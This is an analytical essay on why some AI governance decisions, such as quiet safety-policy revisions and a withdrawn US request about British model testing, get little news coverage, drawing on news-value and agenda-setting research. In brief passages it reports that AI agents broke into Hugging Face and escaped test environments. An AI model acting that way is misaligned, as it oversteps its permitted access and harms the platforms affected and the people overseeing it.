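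Anthropic reversed only part of the decision. It still restricts these requests, but now sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user each time. Willison welcomed the change but thought the company should have dropped the restriction completely.

Most of the people who objected build things with AI models. They had a reason to read the system card, they understood it, and the clause affected their own work. Many were also paying customers. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic was in that position with the 2025 footnote, since weaker protection against insiders affects customers only if someone steals the model.

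### A request that the public learned about when it ended

The Trump administration asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models before release with Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and the risk of misuse. Unlike the changes in the earlier cases, this request could not have been found by reading a public document.

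Most of the public learned of the request only when it ended. On October 11, 2026, the British newspaper the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it. Reuters relayed the report in a story carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. The story gives no date for the original request, so it is unclear how long it was in force or whether any company released a model without British testing because of it.

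The evidence comes from one newspaper's report, so the details could be wrong. If the report is accurate, this is one of the clearest high-stakes cases on the list. Testing before release lets someone outside a company find a dangerous ability while there is still time to act. The request took that check away from a leading government tester for several of the most important developers at once. The request was easy to reverse, but models released in the meantime could no longer be tested before release.

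The developers knew about the request, and British officials presumably noticed if models stopped arriving, but neither group seems to have drawn much public attention to it. This may be partly because the administration could make a request without publishing a rule or holding a vote.

### Two much louder events

OpenAI announced on October 9, 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said they had broken rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. They said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. News organizations covered the story widely within days, and it appeared two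 days before the Telegraph's report on Britain's institute.

The firings directly affected three employees and may have made others less willing to speak. The request about the institute affected outside testing of models used by many millions of people. People could reasonably disagree about which was more important, but it would be hard to argue that the firings were important enough to justify so much more coverage.

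The other widely noticed event came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published an independent investigation in August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2026) article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, the state sued in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their test environments.

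The break-in was not a governance event, but the lawsuit and planned investigations could lead to one. This route to changing the rules is much more visible than any the quiet cases took, and it started only after something had gone wrong.

### The cases nobody reported

The cases here can't include a decision that no reporter, researcher or employee ever mentioned, so the least noticed events are missing. The cases are evidence of what partly noticed events look like, but not of how common unnoticed events are or whether those are more or less important than the ones listed.

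In the British case, the public heard about the request because the administration withdrew it. If the administration had made a similar request to another country's institute and kept it in force, it might never have become public, and this list would have missed it. The list is therefore more likely to include secret decisions that were reversed, which makes reversal look more common than it is.

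The list is also unfair to companies that publish more. Anthropic accounts for three of the seven governance events, partly because it posts old versions of its policy and marks and explains the changes. A company that replaced one web page with another and kept no record would leave its critics much less evidence. The list therefore does not rank companies by how badly they behave.

No standards body appears among the cases either. This is probably because few outsiders follow committee drafts closely enough to complain about them, though it is possible that no committee made an important decision about AI in this period. The cases are also nearly all American, and reports in English are the easiest to find.

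A better method would start with a complete list of decisions and then look for coverage of each. Anthropic's policy is convenient for trying this because Anthropic lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Version 3.3, for instance, took effect in May 2026 and revised the threshold for models that could help produce new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A researcher could count the stories published within a week of each version and ask independent experts who had not seen the counts to rate how much each version mattered. The same method would work for every AI provision in a database of laws such as AGORA, but not for private requests, because there is no complete list of them.

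Even among the noticed cases, greater attention did not consistently go with reversal. Version 3.0 got the most coverage of the company decisions, and its main change stands. Anthropic reversed part of the Fable 5 clause after complaints, mostly from specialists. The administration withdrew its request about Britain's institute before most people knew about the request. Any pattern in seven such different cases would be weak evidence.

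| Event | When it happened | How it became known | Large outlets within a week | Later altered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic narrows a security requirement (version 2.2) | May 14, 2025 | Entry in Anthropic's log; Greenblatt's forum post on May 23 | None known | Replaced in February 2026; protection against insiders is now a recommendation |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment (version 3.0) | February 24, 2026 | Anthropic's blog post; TIME interview | At least 5 | Commitment not restored; Anthropic chose to pause general releases in November 2026 |
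| House passes a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | May 22, 2025 | 404 Media on May 12, before the vote | At least 2, both before the vote | Yes, the Senate removed it |
| Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the ban | July 1, 2025 | Public vote | At least 5 | Removal stood; an executive order in December 2025 pursued a similar aim |
| OpenAI's tax form omits "safely" from its mission | Public in November 2025 | Ebrahim's article in February 2026 | None known | No change known |
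| Anthropic's Fable 5 clause on hidden limits | June 9, 2026 | Readers of the system card | At least 1 | Yes, within days; the limits remain but users can see them |
| US request not to share unreleased models with Britain's institute | Date not public | The Telegraph's report of its reversal, October 11, 2026 | None known for the request; at least 2 for the reversal | Yes, withdrawn |
| OpenAI fires three safety researchers (loud comparison) | Announced October 9, 2026 | OpenAI's announcement | Many | No change known |
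| AI agents break into Hugging Face (loud comparison, an incident) | July 2026 | Public disclosure | Many | Led to a lawsuit by California |

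## Why do journalists cover some AI governance events and not others?

Large outlets seem to have missed Anthropic's 2025 footnote, but they quickly covered OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers. Some of the difference comes from news values, which are features such as conflict, surprise or famous people that make journalists likely to report an event. Some also comes from how newsrooms work, because a reporter has to find a decision before anyone can judge whether it is news.

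### Where the lists of news values come from

The best-known list of factors that make an event news comes from *The Structure of Foreign News* by Galtung and Ruge (1965), two researchers at the Peace Research Institute in Oslo. They compared the world to a huge number of radio stations broadcasting at once, and the journalist to a listener turning the dial. They reasoned that the listener would stop at a signal that was strong, clear, familiar or surprising, and would tend to stay with a station once it was tuned in. From this they derived eight factors they expected to hold in any culture. They added four that they thought mattered at least in "the northwestern corner of the world": whether the event involves powerful nations, whether it involves powerful people, whether reporters can attribute it to individuals, and whether it is bad news.

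Galtung and Ruge described the first eight factors on their list as common-sense psychology. They said the proper test would be to observe journalists at work, but they had no data for that. Instead, they tested predictions about how the factors combine, using 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about the crises in the Congo and Cuba in July 1960 and in Cyprus in the spring of 1964. One prediction was that newspapers print news from a culturally distant country only if it involves powerful people. The Congo cuttings fit this, since top Congolese leaders appeared in 47% of the news items and top Belgian leaders in only 15%.

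Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill, British academics who had both worked as journalists, examined the main stories on the news pages of the Sun, the Daily Mail and the Daily Telegraph during one month of 1999. In *What Is News?* (2001), they tested Galtung and Ruge's factors against these stories and drew up ten news values of their own.

Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, applied the ten values to 711 page leads from ten British newspapers in November 2014. Both read every story and settled disagreements by discussion. They found bad news in 62% of the stories, surprise in 49% and entertainment in 47%. The average story had about three of the ten values. They found some categories too broad and expanded the list to 15, adding conflict, drama, exclusivity, strong pictures or sound, and "shareability" on social media.

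The main objection to these lists is that they describe published stories, not how editors chose among possible ones. Bad news appeared in 62% of page leads. That shows a preference for bad news only if it appeared in less than 62% of the stories editors could have run, and nobody knows that share. A reporter may also choose a story for another reason but write it up as a conflict, and a researcher will then count it as one. Harcup and O'Neill accept that studying published news does not clearly separate why a story was chosen from how it was written. In Galtung and Ruge's sample, foreign agencies supplied about 95% of the news items, so much of the choosing had happened before any Norwegian editor saw a story.

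The lists of news factors also make it easy to explain almost any published story afterwards, because an event can qualify as news in many ways. Galtung and Ruge calculated that if an event needed exactly six of their 12 factors to become news, there would be 924 possible combinations.

### Scoring a footnote and three firings

Galtung and Ruge suggested giving an event one point for each factor it has, and predicted that events with higher totals would be more likely to become news. The table below scores the footnote and the firings this way.

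| Factor | Question | Footnote, May 2025 | Firings, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Does the event take shape between one edition and the next? | No, since its effects would show only if somebody stole a model | Yes |
| Threshold | Is it large or intense? | No | No, it directly affected three people |
| Unambiguity | Is its meaning clear? | No, Anthropic and its critics disagreed about how much it mattered | Yes, three people lost their jobs |
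| Meaningfulness | Is it familiar or relevant to the audience? | No | Yes, most people understand being fired |
| Consonance | Does it fit what people expect? | Yes, many people expect companies to relax their own rules | Yes, many people expect companies to clash with internal critics |
| Unexpectedness | Is it surprising or rare? | No, Anthropic often revises the policy | Yes, companies seldom announce such firings |
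| Continuity | Is the subject already in the news? | No | Yes, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |
| Composition | Does it balance the day's other stories? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Elite nations | Does it concern a powerful country? | Yes | Yes |
| Elite people | Does it concern powerful people? | No | No, the researchers were not famous |
| Persons | Can a reporter tell it as the actions of individuals? | No | Yes |
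| Negativity | Are its consequences bad? | No, nobody had come to harm | Yes |
| **Total** | | **2 of 11** | **9 of 11** |

In Galtung and Ruge's account, consonance and unexpectedness are compatible because news is the surprising part of what already makes sense to people. Composition depends on what other stories each editor had that day, so neither event can be scored on it.

Several of the other scores are debatable. The footnote would gain two points if a change made on a single day counts for frequency and a weaker safeguard counts as harm in itself. The firings would lose two if the dispute over OpenAI's reasons makes them ambiguous and if such announcements are more common than they seem. Even with all four changes, the firings would lead 7 to 4. Anyone who scores these events now knows which of them became news, so scorers who had not seen the coverage would make the test fairer.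 The method also gives every factor the same weight.

The factors also leave out most of what makes a decision high-stakes. Neither list includes how hard a decision is to reverse or whether it removes a check. Harcup and O'Neill's "magnitude" covers the number of people involved and the potential impact, but they found it in only 23% of page leads. An event can therefore matter a great deal and still have few of the listed factors.

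### What governance changes usually lack

Events are easier to cover when they have a victim. Weakening a safety rule makes future harm more likely, but journalists can't interview someone who hasn't been harmed and may never be. Even after a disaster, it could be hard to show that one amendment to the rule caused it.

Journalists can report a decision more easily when it happens at a single moment, but lawmakers and companies often make rules in stages, through drafts, committee texts and revisions. The attempt to ban state AI laws, for example, became much easier to report when the Senate held a separate vote on it.

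Journalists can illustrate some events more easily than others. They can run a photo of a data center, but a photo of a policy document looks like one of any other document. OpenAI's tax form partly avoided this problem because a headline could show the missing word.

Journalists tend to cover open conflict, which technical clauses rarely produce. Most people who would object to such a clause never hear of it, and those who do may complain only on a specialist forum. The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy was different because it came during the company's public dispute with the Pentagon.

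Journalists are more likely to cover an event that involves a famous person, but few readers could name a member of the boards that approve policies or the committees that approve standards. The three researchers drew coverage without being famous, so fame helps but isn't necessary. Harcup and O'Neill also suggested counting large corporations among the powerful, and OpenAI's name probably helped attract coverage.

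Galtung and Ruge argued that an event can make up for lacking one news factor by being strong on another. No person causes an earthquake, but it is bad enough to be news anyway. A change to a safety rule often lacks both a person to focus on and visible harm, so it has little else to make it news.

### Things that fail to happen

Suppose a law requires an agency to publish a report on AI accidents by March 1, and the agency misses the deadline. On March 2 there is no document to read, no announcement and nobody to photograph. A reporter would have to remember the deadline and check. The agency could then say that the report is nearly ready, which would make the story look premature. If the reporter waits, there is no obvious day to publish, because nothing new happens while the report is late.

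Galtung and Ruge observed that the building of a dam goes unnoticed while its inauguration makes the news. An unfilled government post has no comparable event for journalists to cover. There is also no person whose actions they can report, and it is usually unclear whether the government is slow, short of candidates or happy to leave the job empty. Agencies want to publicize their appointments, but they have no reason to announce that a post is still vacant.

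When a promised action doesn't happen, people can create a news event by suing over the missed deadline, writing an open letter or marking the anniversary of the promise. Reporters can also keep lists of what officials and companies said they would do. Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, recommended something similar at a March conference described in *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026), from the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute, a journalism research center. She said that journalists write many stories about announcements but don't often check whether the promises were kept.

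### Newsroom causes

A decision can also go unreported because it falls between two reporters' beats. The House ban on enforcing state AI laws was a short section of a budget bill. Reporters covering Congress had tax cuts and a very close vote to write about, and few technology reporters read budget bills. 404 Media was one of the first outlets to report the ban, probably partly because it specializes in technology.

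Much of the rest of AI news comes from business journalists. Seven business publications, including Forbes, Fortune and CNBC, published about 39% of the American articles on AI's harms that Allaham and colleagues collected, not counting paywalled articles. Business readers want to know how a decision affects companies and investors, and a weaker security standard may affect neither for years. At the Reuters Institute conference, the Bloomberg climate journalist Akshat Rathi said that his newsroom's climate coverage had gained a great deal from climate reporters working with other desks. Similar collaboration could help AI coverage.

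Journalists also depend on companies to tell them what is happening. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen, analyzed eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets and found that industry supplied more sources than any other group. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

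These figures predate ChatGPT, and coverage has since become more skeptical. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023, which found less hype than critics had assumed. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American dailies, also found a cautious tone overall, but a more positive one in accounts where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Skeptical reporters can still depend on companies for news, since even a very critical article about a product launch may have been written because the company chose to announce it.

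Media scholars call press releases and interviews "news subsidies" because they do part of the reporter's work. Harcup and O'Neill cite researchers who argue that newsrooms short of money are more likely to use them and less likely to pursue stories that are expensive to investigate. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite came with an interview, but the 2025 footnote came with only a changelog entry.

Companies can also offer an exclusive, which gives one outlet a story first, or an embargo, which gives several reporters the details early if they agree not to publish before a set time. Both give reporters time to understand a complicated document. Harcup and O'Neill cite a study of Danish television journalists in which having a story first could matter more than how recent it was. But a company is unlikely to arrange an exclusive or an embargo for a change it calls minor. And because a changelog is public,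 a reporter who spots something in it is ahead only until a competitor reads it.

Reporters' lack of expertise makes this worse. To see why the footnote might matter, a reporter had to know what model weights are, what the ASL-3 standard protects against and which insiders the previous version had excluded. Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism told the Reuters Institute conference that jargon makes AI intimidating for journalists who don't specialize in it, and that this helps technology companies. Rathi said that much AI coverage includes no experts, which he called "a real red flag".

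The time needed to read documents also affects what journalists cover. Galtung and Ruge noted that one interview is enough for a story about a person, but that a story about a structure takes many interviews and a lot of data. Time spent reading policy documents is even harder for an editor to justify, because most revisions change little and the reporter may find nothing to print. AI could reduce that time. Reuters journalists recently used custom AI tools to translate, index and search tens of thousands of photographed documents from Syria's former regime, and comparing two versions of a company policy is much easier. A reporter would still have to decide whether a difference matters, and software can't find a decision that isn't in any public document, such as the American request about Britain's AI Security Institute. McIntyre said her investigations rely on slow work with sources, and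 that the lowest-paid workers at technology companies are often more willing to talk.

### How much AI news is about governance?

Researchers have sorted AI news in many ways, but most of their categories do not separate governance from other subjects.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, they sampled 4,000 articles that their search had found but that were not mainly about AI. Two language models summed up the moral of each article, picked keywords for it and rated its tone.

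North American journalists seem to be gloomy in general, not especially gloomy about AI. Their articles about AI were negative 33% of the time, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions, but the North American comparison articles were even more negative, at 41%. The region's AI stories were also 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, though the gap shrank to 5 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone.

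Piper and Pearman group regulation with risk, responsibility, ethics and harm under "caution", so a story about a new law and one about a dangerous chatbot can fall into the same category. Finer categories might have been unreliable, since *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) reports that language models do well at mechanical sorting and worse at classifications that require nuance.

Allaham and colleagues did not report separately how many articles covered governance. They used a language model to find 12,385 articles in their sample that described at least one negative effect of AI, and to sort those effects into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks. The model's category labels closely matched the researchers' own on a test set of 300. Across the six countries, 36% of the articles covered social, economic or environmental harm, 33% covered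 deliberate misuse, and 19% covered safety failures and limitations of AI systems. "Governance failure", meaning regulation that does not keep up with AI, is one of six topics in the social, economic and environmental category, alongside job losses and environmental damage, so it could account for much of the 36% or hardly any.

The clearest exception is *Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026), which uses a much larger dataset of 1,116,091 articles published between November 2022 and June 2026. The researchers sorted the articles into six themes, using keywords in nine languages and a second check on each article's meaning, and assigned 16.6% to regulation and governance.

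The one-sixth figure is a share of articles already selected for governance, not of all AI news. Couaran and colleagues kept only articles that mentioned generative AI and contained some sign of a policy subject. They warn that even this share is probably too high, because the filter and the theme share some vocabulary. They also compared coverage before and after 11 governance milestones, but researchers are unlikely to call an event a milestone if hardly anybody noticed it. *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act*, a study of Spanish digital media, has the same limitation, since the EU's AI Act is among the best-known AI laws. These studies can show how journalists cover well-known decisions, but not how many decisions journalists miss.

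### Are editors right about their readers?

Perhaps readers don't want stories about policy documents, and editors are right to leave them out. There is some evidence for this. Harcup and O'Neill studied 25 of the British news stories shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2014. Seventeen were entertaining, and only three, all from Twitter, concerned powerful people or institutions. The top Facebook story, pictures of icicles, had 586,250 shares, likes and comments. Harcup and O'Neill also cite German research in which online audiences cared less than journalists did about politics, and a Dutch study in which clicks influenced what newspapers covered. Since so few Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, an editor could reasonably doubt that they would read about one clause in a safety policy.

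But the same figures show that editors often ignore what readers share. Powerful people and institutions featured in 30% of the newspapers' page leads and 12% of the most-shared stories. Editors evidently print much political news for other reasons, such as a belief that the public ought to know about it. The comparison is rough because 25 hugely popular stories are not typical, and people read many articles they never share.

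Reader demand explains what journalists leave out of their stories better than it explains why some stories are never written. An editor cannot reject a story that nobody has proposed. There is no sign that anyone offered the footnote to a large outlet, and the request about Britain's institute was not public. Reader demand may be why CNN's article on Anthropic's 2026 rewrite left out the new research threshold, which is much harder to explain than a dropped promise to pause.

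Editors could test their judgment about readers by commissioning a clear article about a little-publicized decision, showing it to a random sample of their site's visitors, and comparing how many finish it with the figure for an ordinary political story. If hardly anyone finished it, editors would have a good commercial reason to skip such stories, but whether they should would remain an open question. Galtung (2020), in *Foreign Correspondence 50 Years Later*, recalled that two separate questions led to the original research, how events become news and why journalists have such a taste for bad news. He called the second question more normative.

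## Why does attention rise, fall and get crowded out?

News values help explain why a firing makes the news and a footnote doesn't, but they explain less about timing. An issue can fill the newspapers for a year and then disappear even though the problem hasn't shrunk. The economist Anthony Downs thought this happens mainly because people lose interest once they see how much money and sacrifice a solution would take, while the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk thought other problems push the issue out.

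### Downs's cycle

Downs set out his theory in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about Americans' sudden interest in the environment, which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length. He described five stages:

1. The problem exists, and is often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people feel confident that the country can solve the problem quickly.
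3. People gradually realize that a solution would cost a lot of money and require sacrifices, partly because the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. Cars cause smog, for example, but people like driving.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or uncomfortable. Another issue is usually entering its second stage by then.
5. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programs created for it usually survive.

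Simonpoli (2023), on a London School of Economics blog, gives the murder of George Floyd and Russia's bombing of Ukraine as recent events that started a second stage. Downs's example of the fifth stage was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which had outlived public interest in the War on Poverty. The office lasted only until a January 1975 law replaced it with another agency.

Downs thought a problem was likely to follow the cycle if most people suffered much less from it than some minority did, if the arrangements behind it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting or no longer exciting. For example, interest in the causes of riots fell when television stopped showing riots every night.

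Weak AI safety rules have all three features. Few people have suffered from them so far, developers and their customers benefit from faster releases, and policy documents are dull. But a problem must excite people to reach the second stage of Downs's cycle, and a change made in a footnote never does. The cycle may therefore describe AI as a whole, while most decisions about AI governance stay in the first stage.

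The evidence on Downs's own example is mixed. Harris pollsters asked Americans to name the two or three biggest problems they wanted the next president or Congress to address. Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern* reports that answers about pollution and ecology dropped sharply after 1970. That fits the cycle, but the article attributes the drop to the growing importance of other issues and a lack of prominent news coverage after 1972. That explanation doesn't require people to have thought about the cost of clean air.

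### Limited room

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), Hilgartner and Bosk treat public attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for in "arenas" such as newspapers, legislatures and courts. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can deal with at once. A newspaper has limited pages and reporters, and a legislature has limited hours for hearings. A problem also needs continual drama to keep its place in an arena.

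According to a summary quoted in the blog post *Celebrity status*, a few problems reach "celebrity status", more get some attention because professionals and activists keep raising them, and most stay on the margins. Arenas also influence one another. A newspaper story can lead to a hearing, which gives reporters another story.

Downs disagrees with Hilgartner and Bosk about what happens when there is little other news. Downs expects interest in a problem to fall anyway, because people have learned what solving it would require. Hilgartner and Bosk expect the problem to stay prominent until it loses its drama or a more dramatic one arrives. They also allow that a problem can be prominent in one arena and almost absent from another, whereas Downs mostly treats the public as a single audience. Only Downs predicts that a problem which has been through the cycle of attention will get more attention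 and effort afterwards than one the public never discovered.

The theories are hard to test against each other because Downs also expected new issues to compete with old ones. A researcher would need cases in which interest in a problem fell when no other issue could have displaced it.

### How quiet periods end

Neither theory explains well when a neglected problem will lead to a new law. The political scientist John Kingdon addressed this question in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on interviews with people working on federal health and transportation policy. He described three "streams" that mostly run separately. In one, officials come to see some conditions as problems; in another, specialists develop proposals; and in the third, the political situation changes through elections and shifts in the national mood. A "policy window" opens when the streams come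 together, and advocates who have a proposal ready can then get it adopted.

A policy window can open without public attention. Some open on a schedule, such as when Congress has to pass a budget. The House's ban on enforcing state AI laws got as far as it did this way. Its supporters had a proposal ready and put it in a budget bill that House leaders badly wanted to pass. Dramatic events open other windows. Scientists' warnings about global warming got little public attention until the extreme heat and drought of the summer of 1988.

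Kingdon's account explains policy windows after they open better than it predicts them. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (Martino et al., 2026) applies the account to its own proposal for age ratings on music and concludes that a window may be approaching. Advocates of almost any proposal could find a problem, a solution and some political interest, and reach the same conclusion.

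Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied much longer periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology to describe policy that barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. During the stable years, a small group of officials, companies and experts controls an issue and shares a favorable view of it. Outsiders break that control by changing how people see the issue or by taking it to an institution the group does not control. American nuclear power was one of their main examples. Its supporters presented it as cheap, modern energy until critics redefined it as a safety problem and took it to other regulators, Congress and the courts.

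Baumgartner and Jones would expect a stable system to produce a long series of small, unnoticed revisions and an occasional complete rewrite. Anthropic's policy fits this pattern, with minor versions in March and May 2025 and a rewrite in February 2026. But Anthropic controlled the document throughout, so the large change did not come from outsiders taking over the issue.

Amber Boydstun's *Making the News* (2013) uses front-page stories from the New York Times between 1996 and 2006 to explain why news coverage is so uneven. Scholars had disagreed about whether journalists rush to whatever has just gone wrong, like a fire brigade, or watch steadily, like a police patrol. Boydstun argues that they do both. An alarm sends reporters to an issue, and some then stay to patrol it, which produces more stories about it. Coverage therefore comes in bursts, and issues where no alarm has gone off get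 very little.

The Hugging Face break-in alerted reporters, and they were probably still monitoring OpenAI when it fired the three researchers, but nobody seems to have been monitoring Anthropic's security standard in May 2025.

### AI from 2023 to 2026

Attention to AI has risen in newspapers, parliaments and company reports since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though by very different amounts. If it had followed Downs's cycle, it should have begun to fall by now.

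| Arena | What researchers counted | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal | Articles with both an AI term and a risk term | 0.31% in 2016 | 7.70% in 2025 |
| 33 national parliaments | Speeches that may concern AI or automation | 1.06% in 2023 | 1.70% in January to April 2026 |
| Company annual reports | Reports that mention AI as a risk | 9.8% in 2023 | 41.2% in 2025 |
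| American public | Answers about technology to Gallup's open question on the most important problem | 1% or less in November 2025 | 1% or less in September 2026 |

The newspaper figures come from *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), for which Shen searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles. The number of matching articles rose most sharply after 2022. Any article with "AI" and a word like "threat" or "crisis" counts as a match, so the total includes some that don't discuss harm from AI. Shen sorted the matches into 18 topics and checked 20 articles from each. In four topics, three or fewer of the 20 discussed such harm.

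*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) draws on about 1.5 million parliamentary speeches. Among the speeches about AI, the share that connected it to work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. AI speeches on other subjects also grew, from about 0.87% to 1.13% of all speeches, so work didn't crowd them out, although it accounted for most of the growth. The first search was deliberately broad, so the true share of speeches about AI is lower than the table shows. In speeches about AI and work, 55.2% of the proposed responses were investment and wider adoption, and 21.8% were regulation, so more attention to AI in parliaments doesn't necessarily mean more attention to governing it.

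Companies reacted later. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the share of annual reports mentioning AI risk rose from 9.8% in 2023 to 30.4% in 2024, the first full reporting cycle after ChatGPT. Incomplete data for 2026 suggest that the share is still rising. Vague mentions of AI became even more common, appearing in 56.1% of reports by 2025.

This evidence doesn't prove Downs wrong. He said the stages vary in length, so a fall in 2027 would still fit his theory, though this flexibility makes the theory very hard to refute. AI keeps producing new events and products, which may keep it exciting for much longer than pollution or poverty. Hilgartner and Bosk's theory fits the evidence slightly better, because they would expect an issue to be prominent in the Wall Street Journal and marginal in another arena, such as the public's own list of problems. But their theory also requires AI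 to have displaced other coverage in the newspaper, which the table doesn't show.

Politicians may have followed the debate about AI rather than led it. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onward. Its preliminary finding was that academics steered the debate while politicians were relatively quiet. In Kingdon's terms, experts were describing problems well before the political stream moved.

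Coverage of AI policy shows the bursts that Boydstun describes. One of the measures that Shen built from Wall Street Journal articles peaked around the development and passage of the EU AI Act, American executive orders, state legislation and companies' voluntary safety commitments. The measure is rough because it comes from one newspaper and one of the 18 topics, but it suggests that the Journal covered AI policy mostly when governments or companies announced something.

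### Disasters and the Olympics

It is hard to show that other news pushes a story out, because covered events are usually bigger than uncovered ones. A simple comparison would therefore mix up the effect of competing news with the effect of size. Researchers need something that changes how much other news there is but has nothing to do with the event.

Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, found that the Olympic Games and other big news stories crowd out coverage of disasters. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the storm's victims got no American relief. About a year earlier, a storm had killed 250 people in India when there was less other news. The networks covered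 it, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid.

Eisensee and Strömberg then tested whether this pattern was general, using data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The evening newscasts covered about 10% of them, and the American government's disaster office gave relief to 19%.

They measured news pressure, which is how much other news is competing for space, as the median number of minutes that a day's newscasts gave to their first three stories. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, the first three stories took up an average of 16 and a half minutes of each half-hour newscast. For each disaster, they averaged news pressure over the following 40 days. They also recorded whether the Olympics took place in that period, since the Olympics fill newscasts and have no connection with how many people a disaster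 kills.

When the top three stories took 2.4 extra minutes, a large difference, a disaster was about 4 percentage points less likely to get coverage and 3 points less likely to get relief. During the Olympics, coverage was about 5 points less likely and relief about 6 points less likely. These are big effects, given that only 10% of disasters get coverage.

The two numbers for news pressure also give an estimate of how much coverage affects relief. Of 100 disasters that happen at a busy time, four would lose coverage and three would lose relief because of the other news. If busy news affects relief only by reducing coverage, then about three of the four disasters that lost coverage lost relief as a result. Eisensee and Strömberg's full estimate, which uses both measures, is that coverage raises the chance of relief by 68 percentage points. The standard error is 25 points, so the true effect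 could be much smaller or larger.

That estimate applies only to disasters that get coverage when little else is happening but not when there is a lot of other news. An enormous earthquake gets coverage and aid either way, and a minor landslide gets neither. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage raises the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points.

The main objection is that busy news might reduce relief by distracting officials directly, rather than by reducing coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg checked this by removing the busiest third of observations in each year. Moderately busy news seems unlikely to leave an ambassador too distracted to act. The effects stayed about the same or grew. Leaving out the most politically contentious Olympics made no difference either.

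They also looked for "disaster fatigue", the boredom that Downs might expect, and found the opposite. Networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered a similar one on another continent within the previous three days. Other news can crowd a story out, but it can also help if it is on the same subject.

The type of disaster also mattered. To have the same chance of coverage, a drought had to kill 40,000 people for every one killed by a volcano. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar bias in 135 million articles from 123 countries since 2016, with earthquakes, accidents and wildfires getting more coverage than floods, droughts and extreme heat. Even in a week with little other news, a slow problem is much less likely to be covered than a sudden one. This is discouraging for AI governance, where most of the damage from a bad rule would come slowly.

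Duck of Minerva's *The Olympics Make You Care Less About Milwaukee* relays the news pressure result in terms of casualties. A disaster at the busiest time for news needs six times as many casualties as one at the quietest time to have the same chance of relief.

### Choosing the day

Eisensee and Strömberg studied events that nobody could schedule, but governments and companies can choose when to act, and they may choose a day when few people are paying attention.

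In a 2015 working paper, *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, Durante and Zhuravskaya matched daily data on Israeli and Palestinian attacks with the content of American evening news. Israeli attacks were more likely when important events unrelated to Israel were expected to dominate American news the next day. Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern. If some outside factor had simply made busy news and attacks rise and fall together, the pattern would probably have appeared in Palestinian attacks too.

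In the published version, *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* (2018), Durante and Zhuravskaya report that the timing applied only to attacks that risked civilian casualties and that Israel could postpone with little disadvantage. It also depended on predictable events, as one would expect if the attacks were planned around them. Their analysis of newscasts suggests that the aim was to minimize next-day coverage, which tends to carry the most negative emotional content. The study does not show that coverage would have prevented the attacks.

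Companies can choose their timing too. DellaVigna and Pollet (2009), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, compared how the stock market reacts to profit reports on Fridays and on other weekdays, on the theory that the coming weekend distracts investors. The immediate price response to Friday reports was 15% weaker and the delayed response was 70% larger, so investors did take in the news, but later. Trading volume around Friday reports was also 8% lower.

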